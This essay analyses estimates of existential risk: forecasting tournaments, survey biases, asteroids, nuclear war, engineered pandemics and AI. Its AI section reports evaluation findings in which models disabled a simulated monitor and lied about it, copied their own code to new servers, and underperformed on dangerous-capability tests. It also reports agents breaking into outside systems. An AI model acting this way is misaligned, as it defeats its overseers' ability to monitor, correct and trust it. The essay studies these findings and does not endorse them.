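Late in Thorstad's conversation with Pierson and Gibert, Pierson used surveys to press him on his low estimate. She said that ordinary Americans and Chinese people put the risk between 1 in 20 and 1 in 7, superforecasters at about 1 in 100, and experts at about 1 in 20. These estimates are all lower than Ord's figure and the 1 in 2 that some people give, though the top of the public's range comes close to Ord's. They are also all higher than 1 in 10,000. Pierson asked whether Thorstad was willing to say that all these people were wrong.

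"More or less," he replied.

There is good reason to agree with him about the public's answers. *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, by Coleman and colleagues, is a study of public opinion, and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran its own public survey. One of FRI's results, noted in a comment below its announcement, is that estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people were asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of a percentage. A fall of that size would turn 1 in 20 into 1 in 20 million. The examples given with the odds version may have nudged people towards small numbers, but a percentage scale nudges them towards numbers between 1 and 99. We can't learn how dangerous the century is from answers that depend so heavily on the format of the question.

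An FRI employee replied that the size of the effect had surprised everyone, but that the effect probably mattered less for the tournament, because most experts already had views and superforecasters are used to small probabilities. That seems plausible, though a reader pointed out that the effect could be a thousand times weaker and still make an enormous difference.

Thorstad's general objection was that the answers vary too widely. He said we would expect such scattered forecasts if forecasters had a strong bias, a lot of random error and very little real knowledge. The tournament data contain some large disagreements. The median superforecaster put the risk of extinction from AI by 2030 at 1 in a million, while one superforecaster's first answer was about 22 per cent. Five of the 157 people who gave a total for 2100 put it at exactly zero, although nobody has the evidence to justify that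 figure.

Thorstad added that averaging such answers pushes the result up. Suppose nine people say 1 in 10,000 and a tenth says 10 per cent. The mean is about 1 per cent, a hundred times what nine of the ten believe. Some published figures have this problem. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers led by Katja Grace, the mean estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad within a century was 14.4 per cent, and the median was 5 per cent. But FRI reported medians, and in the example the median is still 1 in 10,000. For the superforecasters' median total to be 1 per cent, at least half of them had to give an answer that high, so a few alarmed people could not have produced it. Thorstad's objection to averages is therefore not enough to reject Pierson's figures, although a bias that most forecasters share would move the median too.

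His last point was that superforecasters earned their title on questions that resolve within a couple of years. Hadshar says much the same, and warns that there is little evidence their skill extends to distant dates, technical subjects or events without precedent. Skill with small probabilities is also hard to test, because forecasting contests often use a penalty equal to the square of the error. Someone who says 1 per cent when the truth is 1 in 10,000 loses about 0.0001 points each time the event doesn't happen, so she can exaggerate rare dangers a hundredfold for years and still finish near the top.

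FRI published the first results in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. On 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. The near-term record therefore gives no reason to prefer one group's total to the other's, although the experts' is six times higher.

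Both groups underestimated progress in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the scores that language models later achieved on three standard tests. Experts had given a probability of 21.4 per cent to the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, and superforecasters 9.3 per cent. For MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, the figures were 25 and 7.2 per cent.

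Their estimates of the danger from AI would probably also be somewhat higher today, but a survey after the tournament suggests the rise would be limited. FRI asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 per cent to 1 per cent, and the AI experts' from 2 per cent to 6 per cent. On these figures, even a superforecaster who became certain that such systems were coming would be far below Ord's 10 per cent.

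Most of the disagreement is about what powerful AI would do. Many teams argued that killing almost everyone would be extremely difficult, because millions of people live in remote places where an AI would have little reason to hunt them down. Others replied that an AI might invent weapons nobody has thought of, or change the environment for its own purposes until humans could not survive. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that months of argument hardly shifted either side. In a smaller, later Forecasting Research Institute project, 22 people who disagreed about AI worked through the question together. The concerned group put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 per cent.

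The forecasts also depend on who took part. FRI recruited some of the experts through organisations that work on existential risk, and about 42 per cent of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most of his fellow participants and who noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning among the experts he dealt with. The experts' 6 per cent therefore partly reflects the opinions of a community that already took the subject seriously, and it would be a mistake to treat it as a scientific consensus.

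However, the superforecasters' estimate of 1 in 100 doesn't fit either side well. Thorstad has said that if he had to give a number, it would be a couple of orders of magnitude below Ord's 1 in 6, or roughly 1 in 600. The superforecasters' estimate is six times higher than that. It is also 17 times lower than Ord's, though some of that difference is due to Ord's broader definition.

### Should governments use these numbers?

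In a 2024 essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that probabilities of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes. Astronomers can calculate the risk of an asteroid ending civilisation from physics and smaller impacts, even though nobody has seen it happen. For AI, they found neither a suitable set of past cases nor a tested theory, which leaves only personal judgement. They accept that people may act on such judgements in their own lives, but think a government that wants to restrict what its citizens do owes them reasons they can examine, which a forecaster's personal judgement doesn't provide.

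They still recommend that governments address the danger, through policies that would make sense across a wide range of estimates and would do some good even if the risk were negligible.

One answer is that if nobody can defend an estimate of 10 per cent, nobody can defend 1 in 10,000 either, so a government that leaves AI alone is also acting on a guess. Narayanan and Kapoor's preferred policies avoid only some of this difficulty, because a measure that protects against one future with few drawbacks can do serious harm in another. Officials have to decide how much harm to accept, and that decision implies some view of how likely the danger is, whether or not they write it down.

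Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, has compared advanced AI to a message from a superior alien civilisation announcing that it will arrive in a few decades. Earth has no record of earlier visits to estimate the danger from, but it would be absurd to wait for one before doing anything. The comparison is a good reply to anyone who thinks a missing probability is a reason for calm. It helps less with finding the total, because it assumes a credible message that something powerful is coming, and people disagree about how far AI development amounts to such a message.

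Someone who accepts their criticism of personal judgement about unprecedented events can't use the experts' 6 per cent to show that the century is dangerous, or the superforecasters' 1 per cent to show that it is fairly safe.

### Where do the totals come from?

Even an accurate total would not be independent evidence if forecasters had reached it by adding up their estimates for particular causes. FRI asked for the total as a separate question, but it could not stop forecasters from basing their answers on the causes they had just been thinking about.

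Metaculus, a public forecasting website, offers an informal test. In its "Ragnarök" series, forecasters predict whether a catastrophe will kill a tenth of humanity this century, then suppose that one has happened and say what caused it. Their answers to the second kind of question give a cause's share of the risk.

According to *The Extinction Tournament*, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a catastrophe at 30 per cent in the summer of 2022 and 38 per cent a year later, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Over the same period, their estimate for an AI catastrophe rose from 6 to 15 per cent, while the remainder went from 24 to 23 per cent. AI's share of the total roughly doubled, from 20 to 39 per cent, and the total rose by almost as much as the estimate for AI. This is what we would expect if the total were the sum of separate estimates for each cause. If the forecasters had started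 with strong general evidence that some catastrophe was coming, new grounds for suspecting AI would have made them suspect the other causes less. One year of forecasts from one website is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that the forecasters had a view of the total that was independent of their estimates for each cause.

The correlation between causes in the tournament suggests another possibility, that a person starts with a general sense of how fragile the world is and turns it into a number for each cause. Her total would then come from the same feeling as her separate estimates, not from adding them up. That feeling is useful evidence only if something about the world produced it. A commenter on FRI's announcement guessed that personality might explain a good deal, with anxious people more inclined to believe that the world is dangerous. Nobody has tested that guess on the participants.

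A forecast of 1 or 6 per cent would count as independent evidence only if it had a Bayes factor above 1. It could have one if the forecasters had noticed warning signs that others had missed. Judging by their written arguments, they relied on past epidemics, the difficulty of killing everyone and well-known stories about AI. Someone who has already weighed those arguments would count them twice if she also raised her estimate because the forecasters found them persuasive.

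Suppose instead that she adopts the superforecasters' total of 1 per cent. They made their forecasts in 2022, long after the research on asteroids and nuclear winter, so their total already reflects most of the reassuring evidence. If she now rules out nuclear war and every natural cause but keeps the total fixed, only 0.08 percentage points have to be reassigned to other causes. AI, engineered pathogens and everything unlisted would share 1 per cent instead of 0.92. With the experts' total, they would share 6 per cent instead of about 5.4. A fixed total from either group would limit the risk from AI to well below Ord's 1 in 10.

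### Everything not on the list

Experiments on how people judge incomplete lists show where such surveys are likely to go wrong. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start, with branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, engine, mischief and "all other problems". Participants divided the probability among the branches. A second group got a diagram without the starting system, ignition or mischief branches. Those faults could still happen, so the second group should have included their probability under "all other problems".

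| Branch | Full diagram | Shortened diagram | If the missing faults were impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26% | 43% | 43% |
| Fuel system | 19% | 31% | 32% |
| Engine | 8% | 12% | 12% |
| Starting system, ignition and mischief | 39% | not shown | 0% |
| All other problems | 8% | 14% | 13% |

"All other problems" should have risen from 8 to 47 per cent, but it rose only to 14. The last column, calculated from the first group's answers, shows what they should have said if someone had proved that the three missing kinds of fault could not occur. It matches the second group's answers almost perfectly. People treated unmentioned causes as if they had been ruled out. Experienced mechanics also failed to allow properly for the missing kinds of fault.

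Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler built a general theory on results like these in 1994. In their support theory, people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. If s(A) is the support a person finds for description A, and s(B) is the support for its alternative, she judges the probability of A to be s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)). Breaking a description into parts usually increases its support, because each part reminds her of possibilities she would otherwise overlook.

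Tversky and Koehler asked students what percentage of deaths in the United States have natural causes, and the average answer was 58 per cent. Other students gave separate figures for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, which added up to 73 per cent. For unnatural causes, the single estimate averaged 32 per cent, and the separate estimates added up to 53 per cent. The AI researchers in Grace's survey showed an extreme form of this effect, giving a higher figure for a part than for the whole. Their median was 5 per cent for extinction or a similar disaster from AI, but 10 per cent when the question specified that humans had lost control of it.

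For existential risk, these two tendencies bias the total in opposite directions. Separate questions about AI, pathogens and nuclear war bring detailed stories to mind, while survival stays a single vague alternative, so people may overestimate each risk, and these errors add up in the sum. But people asked about a short list will probably underestimate the dangers missing from it. The experts' forecasts of catastrophe fit the first pattern, because their estimates for separate causes add up to more than their estimate of the total, but the superforecasters' forecasts of extinction don't fit it. A proper test would compare each participant's own total with the sum of her estimates for separate causes, since group medians can hide or exaggerate the difference.

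The effect on each cause's share of the risk is clearer. Suppose someone assumes that a catastrophe will happen and rules out the scrutable causes, leaving only AI and engineered pandemics. Using Ord's estimates for those two, she will put the probability that AI is the cause at 75 per cent. If she also includes the unforeseen causes and the other human-made ones, that probability falls to 54 per cent.

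## Which causes have been ruled out, and which can now be assessed?

The calculations so far have assumed that researchers have ruled out the scrutable causes. In his conversation with Pierson and Gibert, Thorstad dismissed those causes in a few seconds and gave no figures. Both the evidence behind his answers and what it proves vary a good deal.

### Impossible, improbable or unproven

Scientists can sometimes show that a disaster is nearly impossible. In a runaway greenhouse effect, a planet grows so hot that its oceans boil away, as may have happened on Venus. Earth absorbs too little sunlight for that, and climate scientists think that burning all our fossil fuels would almost certainly not trigger it. After a finding like this, the estimated risk from that cause should fall to almost zero, and most of what remains is the chance that the scientists are wrong.

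Other disasters are possible, but researchers can measure how rare they are. Astronomers, for example, can work out how often asteroids hit planets. The measured rate should replace whatever a person believed before, whether she was alarmed or relaxed, and it gives her a definite number, however small, to include in her estimate of the total risk.

People also call a cause "ruled out" when researchers have looked for a convincing account of how it could end humanity and have not found one. The more likely they were to find one if the danger were real, the more their failure should lower the estimate. Suppose a cause starts with a 10 per cent chance of being a real danger, and nobody finds a convincing account of a danger that doesn't exist. If researchers would find the account of a real danger nine times in ten, their failure lowers the estimate to about 1 per cent. If they would find it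 only one time in five, the estimate falls to about 8 per cent.

Thousands of scientists have studied nuclear war openly for decades, so their failure to find a way it could cause extinction is strong evidence against that risk. A few years of thought about a technology that nobody has built yet is a much less thorough search, so failing to find a convincing route to extinction is less reassuring.

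### Five well-studied causes

The table gives Ord's 2020 estimates for five causes. They cover existential catastrophes of every kind over a hundred years, not only extinction.

| Cause | Ord's estimate | Main evidence | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 | Telescope surveys, craters | A large impact is very improbable |
| Supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 | Deposits from past eruptions | Eruptions are rare, and people have survived them |
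| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | Human history, extinctions of other species | Disease alone rarely wipes out a species |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Climate and crop models | There is no known way for a war to kill everyone |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Physics, past climates | Runaway warming is nearly impossible, and there is no known way for lesser warming to kill everyone |

Together they come to about 0.2 per cent.

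The evidence is best for asteroids. An asteroid more than ten kilometres wide, like the one that killed off the dinosaurs, hits Earth about once in 150 million years, or a 1 in 1.5 million chance in an average century. Astronomers believe they have found nearly all asteroids of that size that come near Earth, and none is on course to hit us. Ord therefore put the chance for the next hundred years below 1 in 150 million. His estimate in the table is higher because it also covers smaller asteroids, which are more common, and comets, which can arrive with little warning.

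Geologists estimate from rocks that a supervolcano erupts about once every 17,000 years, though the true interval could be anywhere from 5,000 to 48,000. At that rate, the chance of an eruption this century is about 1 in 170. An eruption could ruin harvests around the world for several years. But people lived through the eruption of Toba in Sumatra about 74,000 years ago, and at one archaeological site in South Africa life seems to have carried on much as before. If 1 in 170 is right, Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 for existential catastrophe implies that about one such eruption in 60 would be an existential catastrophe. That fraction is a judgement.

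Thorstad pointed out that we can name only one mammal species that died out because of a pandemic, a rat that lived on a single island. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people without ending civilisation there. The forecasting tournament defined extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. To reduce 8 billion people to that level, a disease would have to leave fewer than one person in 1.6 million alive. History is a limited guide, because our ancestors didn't travel by air or live in cities of 20 million, but they also didn't have vaccines. The superforecasters' median for extinction from a natural pathogen was about 1 in 55,000, lower than Ord's figure, which also covers a collapse without recovery.

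Most victims of a nuclear war would die of hunger. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues modelled a war between the United States and Russia that put 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere, and found that more than 5 billion people could starve. A team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, studying a smaller war between India and Pakistan, had concluded that far less soot would rise high enough to cool the climate for years. Even in Xia's worst case, people in places such as Australia and New Zealand could probably still feed themselves. That conclusion applies to arsenals of roughly the present size, but the treaty that Ord worried about in 2024 expired in February 2026, and no treaty now limits the two largest arsenals.

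One way climate change might cause extinction is through heat. Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber calculated in 2010 that about 7°C of warming would make some regions too hot and humid for a person to survive outdoors, and that 11 or 12°C would do the same to most places where people now live. Under present policies, warming is projected to reach a little under 3°C by 2100, and even at 12°C the coldest regions would remain habitable. It is therefore very hard to see how heat alone could kill everyone this century.

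This work is reassuring mostly about extinction. We know much less about whether humanity would recover from a collapse. Suppose the chance of a large nuclear war this century is 20 per cent. The existential risk is then 0.2 per cent if civilisation would fail to recover from one such war in a hundred, and 2 per cent if it would fail to recover from one in ten. Nobody has data to distinguish these cases. Epidemics and conquest may have killed up to 90 per cent of the people in parts of Mexico and Central America in the sixteenth century, but people elsewhere still had crops, tools and written knowledge, and there might be no such outsiders after a worldwide collapse.

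So we can assess the risk of extinction from nuclear war, severe climate change and supervolcanoes, but only part of their risk of existential catastrophe. The premise that researchers have ruled out the causes we can assess is much easier to defend for extinction than for existential risk in Ord's sense.

### Disasters in combination

Some researchers think it is a mistake to assess causes one at a time. In "Climate Endgame" (2022), Luke Kemp and colleagues argued that scientists had neglected the worst outcomes of climate change, and that warming might do the most damage by contributing to wars, famines and epidemics and by making societies less able to cope with them. Assessing only whether warming could kill everyone by itself would miss these effects.

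The chance of two disasters coinciding through bad luck adds little to the risk. Suppose two disasters each have a 5 per cent chance of happening this century, and humanity would survive either one but not both in the same decade. If they are independent, the chance of both happening in the same decade is about 1 in 4,000. But if the first disaster makes the second 50 per cent likely within a few years, the chance is at least 2.5 per cent, a hundred times higher. The strength of the objection therefore depends on the evidence that one disaster would cause another.

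There is reasonable evidence that some disasters would cause or worsen others. Crop failures can contribute to conflict, for example, and a war would disrupt vaccine production. The evidence is weak for other pairs, such as a pandemic and a nuclear war. A pandemic that killed half of humanity would leave the survivors with more stored food per person, and it is not obvious why it would lead to a nuclear exchange. To cause extinction, the two disasters together would also have to reach the remote communities that each would have spared on its own.

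If Kemp and colleagues are right, both sides of the original argument should be more careful about calling causes "ruled out". Total risk would fall by less than Thorstad supposes, because the well-studied causes would still carry some danger. But less of the risk would come from AI and unknown technologies alone. It would also be unclear which cause to count a catastrophe under. If warming helped start a war in which someone released an engineered virus, the catastrophe could be counted equally well under three entries in Ord's table.

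### When the analysis may be wrong

A calculation can also be mistaken, and for very small risks this possibility may matter more than the answer. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why. When experts calculate that a disaster has a 1 in a billion chance of happening, what they have found is its chance if their argument is sound. To get the real probability, we have to allow for a flaw. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound", the rule is:

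P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The total risk is the risk if the analysis is sound, multiplied by the chance that it is sound, plus the risk if the analysis is flawed, multiplied by the chance that it is flawed. Ord and his co-authors give an example in which the calculated risk is 1 in a billion, the chance of a flaw is 1 in 1,000, and the risk if there is a flaw is also 1 in 1,000. The total is just over 1 in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure. If the risk given a flaw were 1 in 100 instead, the total would be about 1 in 100,000, almost all of it from the possibility of a mistake.

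The chance of a serious flaw in the experts' work may be higher than 1 in 1,000. One analysis estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every paper were scrutinised as closely as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get the dose of a drug wrong 1 to 2 per cent of the time, even though a patient's life may depend on it. About 11 per cent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors.

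Ord and colleagues suggest estimating the chance of a flaw in a study by asking whether the theory is good enough for the purpose, whether the model applies it properly to the case, and whether the calculations are right. The chance that the argument is sound is the product of the probabilities that each answer is yes, where the second probability assumes that the theory is adequate. With invented figures of 99.9 per cent for the theory, 99 per cent for the model and 99.9 per cent for the calculations, the chance of a flaw is about 1.2 per cent. A spacecraft sent to Mars was lost in 1999, although the theory of gravity was adequate, because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

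Their test case was the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, which some people feared would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano mentioned probabilities below 1 in 10^40 in a talk at Oxford. Nobody can be that sure of an argument. Even if the chance of a flaw in the argument were 1 in a million, and the risk given a flaw were also 1 in a million, the total risk would be 1 in a trillion. That is still tiny, but it is 10^28 times larger than the figure Mangano mentioned.

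When the calculated risk is 1 in a billion, almost any mistake that matters will mean that the true risk is higher, because it can't be much lower. The objection that a mistake could just as easily mean a lower risk would be a good one if the calculated risk were moderate.

We can answer another objection, that every argument might be flawed and so no cause could ever be ruled out, by finding a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. For example, suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that the telescope surveys of asteroids are badly wrong. We would still know from craters that a ten-kilometre asteroid hits Earth in only 1 century in 1.5 million. Allowing for the flaw roughly doubles the risk for this century, from 1 in 150 million to 1 in 75 million, which is still low enough to ignore.

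The research on surviving nuclear war has no supporting evidence of that quality, because no large nuclear war has happened. Someone might think there is a 5 per cent chance that this research is badly wrong and, if it is, a 5 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe this century. That would add 0.25 percentage points to Ord's estimate of 0.1 per cent. But Ord helped develop this formula twelve years before his table appeared, and he meant his figures as best guesses with everything considered, so adding the correction may count the same doubt twice.

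The correction also barely changes larger estimates. A small chance of error might raise an estimate of 0.001 per cent to 0.002 per cent, but it would raise an estimate of 10 per cent only to 10.001 per cent. The correction can explain why the risk from a well-studied cause should not be zero, but it would bring that risk near Ord's figure for AI only if the chance of error and the risk if the estimate is wrong were both large.

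### Engineered pandemics

The dispute is harder to settle for engineered pathogens, because they lack the long record that natural diseases have left. Ord put the risk from them at 1 in 30. Thorstad told Pierson and Gibert that he had written a great deal trying to find a detailed argument for such a risk and hadn't found one. When he pressed people who believed in it, they replied that the details were an information hazard, meaning knowledge that could help someone do harm. He says he asked a senior effective altruist why they didn't take the argument to the CIA, and got no response.

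Sceptics add that a pathogen that could end humanity would need several properties that tend to conflict. It would have to spread easily before people felt ill, kill almost everyone it infected, survive in every climate and overcome the natural resistance that some people have to almost any disease. Changing one property often affects another. In 2012 Ron Fouchier's team altered a bird flu virus so that it could spread between ferrets through the air, and none of the ferrets that caught it that way died.

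Defenders of a high estimate can reply that evolution doesn't select viruses for killing everyone, but a designer could aim for that. Someone could also release several pathogens in many places at once, which wouldn't be expected to happen naturally. And Ord's figure covers a hundred years of progress in biology, so what laboratories can do now is only a rough guide to the risk. Months of discussion in the forecasting tournament widened the gap between biosecurity experts and superforecasters. The experts raised their median estimate of the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen from 0.7 to 1 per cent, while the superforecasters cut theirs from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent.

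In December 2024, 38 scientists published a detailed warning in the journal *Science* about mirror bacteria, organisms made of molecules that are mirror images of those in all known life. The immune systems of humans and many animals and plants might not recognise them. Nobody can make such bacteria yet. An EA Forum post, *moderately skeptical of risks of mirror biology*, responds that the many uncertainties in the scientists' report should leave people closer to their initial estimates, and that newly identified risks mostly turn out to be overestimated. It gives nanotechnology and the hole in the ozone layer as earlier scares, and predicts that the danger from mirror bacteria will prove smaller than it looks or cheap to prevent. But a danger that can be prevented is different from one that was overestimated. The ozone hole was a real danger that governments dealt with by phasing out the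 chemicals that caused it, so it is a poor example of a false alarm.

If people with a good argument would keep it secret, its absence from the journals is little evidence that it doesn't exist. People with a bad argument could also claim that it must stay secret, so the claim gives an outsider little reason to think the argument is good. She should stay close to her earlier estimate whether she finds no published argument or hears that a secret one exists. As Thorstad's question about the CIA suggests, a reviewer with a security clearance and no stake in the answer could read the argument and publish only her verdict.

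Some of the obstacles are legal. A study of whether AI helps people make biological weapons could break national security laws or the Biological Weapons Convention, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science written with guidance from over 100 experts. Researchers therefore test people on harmless tasks that require similar skills. Governments also classify much of the relevant information, and some laboratories withhold their results.

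The available evidence suggests that AI systems can supply a lot of knowledge about this kind of work. One model outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists at working out what had gone wrong in a laboratory procedure. Scientists have also used an AI model to design a heavily modified virus, though it infects bacteria, not people. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a weapon.

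Laboratory work also requires skills that people usually learn by practice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test of whether AI can supply these skills. The researchers gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks in a laboratory in Massachusetts, with a list of goals and no instructions. The tasks resembled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a virus not known to cause disease. Seventy-seven participants, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading chatbots of mid-2025, with the chatbots' safety filters switched off. The other 76 could use only the internet.

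Four people in the AI group completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five in the other group (6.6 per cent). The AI group did better at growing human cells, with 69 per cent succeeding compared with 55 per cent of the other group, although that gap could be due to chance. Of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, 21 were reached by more people in the AI group. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups said that YouTube had helped them more than any single chatbot.

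The trial was less informative than its size suggests. Its designers expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish. Because so few people did, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. A real project would be harder than the trial, because it would also require people to obtain materials and set up a laboratory. But newer models may give better help, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

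Before the trial, the team surveyed experts and superforecasters, who expected 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group to succeed. They far overestimated how much AI would help, and also overestimated how well untrained people would do without it. This is a small sample of their judgement, but it concerns a step in one of the catastrophes they are asked to forecast.

The trial is a good reason to doubt that a chatbot from 2025 could turn an untrained person into a virologist in two months, but it provides little evidence about governments or trained scientists. Most of the biosecurity experts interviewed for Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* were more worried about skilled attackers than about novices. They also had reassuring evidence that skill alone leads few people to attempt mass murder. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates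 in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet the deadliest biological attack in the country's modern history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people.

Steph Batalis, a researcher quoted by Transformer, says there have been fewer than about two dozen biological attacks in history. That is too few to show whether would-be attackers lack knowledge, materials or the desire to go through with it. None of those attacks came close to threatening humanity, so we can learn even less from them about the rare attack that might.

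Researchers can therefore partly assess the risk from engineered pandemics. They can measure who is able to carry out a procedure and which suppliers will sell the DNA. They can't yet say whether a pathogen could end humanity, and the difference between estimates of 1 in 30 and 1 in 10,000 depends mostly on that.

### Does "no evidence" still describe AI?

In early 2025 Thorstad included future AI among the areas "where there's no evidence". That was an exaggeration then and is more of one now, though most of the evidence that has appeared is not about existential catastrophe.

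Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" for a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, the systems would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and access to computers, money or infrastructure that gave them the opportunity. Researchers can study each of these before any disaster happens.

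Researchers have found early signs of the abilities an AI system would need to escape human control. When told to achieve a goal "at all costs", some models disabled a simulated monitoring system and gave false answers when asked about it. Another model copied what researchers had told it was its own code to new servers. Some models scored lower than usual on tests of dangerous abilities after reading that a high score would lead to restrictions. Researchers arranged all these situations, and the models usually failed in basic ways or got caught. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues concluded that current AI systems did not pose an immediate risk of loss of control, partly because agents lost track of long tasks and could not cope with unexpected obstacles.

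A judgement of that kind soon goes out of date. By their own figures, the length of task that agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, so it would have more than doubled again by October. There is also now some evidence of unwanted behaviour outside artificial experiments. Later in 2026, AI developers disclosed several incidents in which agents took unauthorised actions, including breaking into outside organisations' systems.

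None of this is direct evidence about extinction. To cause an existential catastrophe after a break-in, an AI system would have to avoid shutdown for a long time, obtain resources, defeat or mislead everyone who tried to stop it, and do something from which humanity could not recover. Researchers have seen parts of the early steps but not the last one. Bengio and colleagues say there is too little evidence to determine whether today's abilities and tendencies would lead to a loss of control. They report that some experts find human extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. In July, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still listed assessing loss-of-control risk as a research priority.

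How much the behaviour should change someone's estimate depends on how likely she would have thought it if AI were harmless. A sceptic can say that even harmless AI might behave this way, because models learn from human writing, which is full of lies and schemes, and because researchers went looking for bad behaviour. If she would have given the behaviour a 45 per cent chance if AI posed no real danger, and a 90 per cent chance if it did, the evidence has a Bayes factor of 2. It would raise an estimate of 10 per cent to 18 per cent, and an estimate of 0.1 per cent to 0.2 per cent.

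Someone who is more concerned can answer that researchers predicted this behaviour years before any model showed it, when many people dismissed the idea. A sceptic who would then have given it only a 10 per cent chance of appearing in harmless systems would have a Bayes factor of 9, and would have to raise their probability that AI is a real danger from 10 per cent to 50. People can easily claim afterwards that they expected the behaviour all along. Both sides could avoid this argument by writing down now what they expect to see in the next few years if AI is a real danger and if it isn't.

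People concerned about AI risk point out that good behaviour in tests has become less reassuring, because models often recognise that they are being tested. Sceptics worry that this makes the case for danger impossible to refute, since bad behaviour counts as evidence of danger and good behaviour counts as concealment. But a pass can still be weak evidence of safety. If a dangerous model would pass 95 per cent of the time and a safe one 99 per cent, a pass makes danger very slightly less likely. For stronger evidence, researchers need tests that a dangerous model would often fail.

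Developers face the same problem when they assess their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it applied its stricter biological safeguards because of what the model could do in tests. According to Transformer, the company also said it didn't know how far the help it measured in those tests would translate to the real world. Two months earlier, OpenAI had described GPT-5.2 as close to being able to help novices cause severe biological harm. Both assessments were reasons for precautions, but neither included a probability of human extinction.

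A government may not need a precise probability before it acts. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after NASA dismissed engineers' warnings. Like people who warn about AI, the engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on. The essay argues that when the possible harm is great enough, a warning deserves attention even if it rests on a rough probability from expert judgement. One objection is that this would let anyone demand attention by inventing a large enough disaster. The essay replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

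Thorstad would not accept that reply, because he thinks those probabilities are far too high. The comparison with *Challenger* is also limited, because the engineers were worried about a particular rubber seal that had been damaged on earlier flights and that they could test in the cold. Researchers can examine some of the parts that an AI catastrophe would need, but they have no past cases of all those parts working together.

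## Should the failure of the examined causes lower the estimate for the others?

Someone who finds the direct evidence about AI and engineered pathogens thin might look at what happened to older fears, as Thorstad does. He told Pierson and Gibert that the older claims about extinction had all failed on examination, compared the people making new ones to the boy who cried wolf, and asked, "where were the wolves?" He thinks we should therefore lower our estimates for the remaining causes, and his own were already low.

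The claim that ruling out some causes should lower the estimate for the others is stronger than the claim that total risk falls as causes are ruled out. It fails if the causes are independent, like the ten in the earlier example. Thorstad therefore needs a factor shared by the causes that would make a discovery about nuclear war evidence about AI. He suggests human resilience and the poor record of past alarms.

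### How much nine harmless causes can tell us about a tenth

Suppose every possible cause of catastrophe has the same chance of being a real danger, but nobody knows whether that chance is 1 in 3 or 1 in 1,000. Each cause that researchers rule out is then evidence that the chance is low, and so a reason to worry less about the causes they haven't studied.

Statisticians often describe an uncertain frequency with a Beta distribution, written Beta(*a*, *b*). Here *a* acts like the number of dangerous causes already seen and *b* like the number of harmless ones, so the estimated probability that any one cause is dangerous starts at *a* / (*a* + *b*). Ruling out *k* causes adds *k* to *b*, which lowers the estimate for the next cause to *a* / (*a* + *b* + *k*).

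Three people who all start at 10 per cent can respond very differently to the same research.

| Starting view | None ruled out | 1 ruled out | 3 ruled out | 9 ruled out | 9 ruled out, with the high-risk assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(10, 90) | 10% | 9.9% | 9.7% | 9.2% | 100% |
| Beta(1, 9) | 10% | 9.1% | 7.7% | 5.3% | 100% |
| Beta(0.1, 0.9) | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 1% | 100% |

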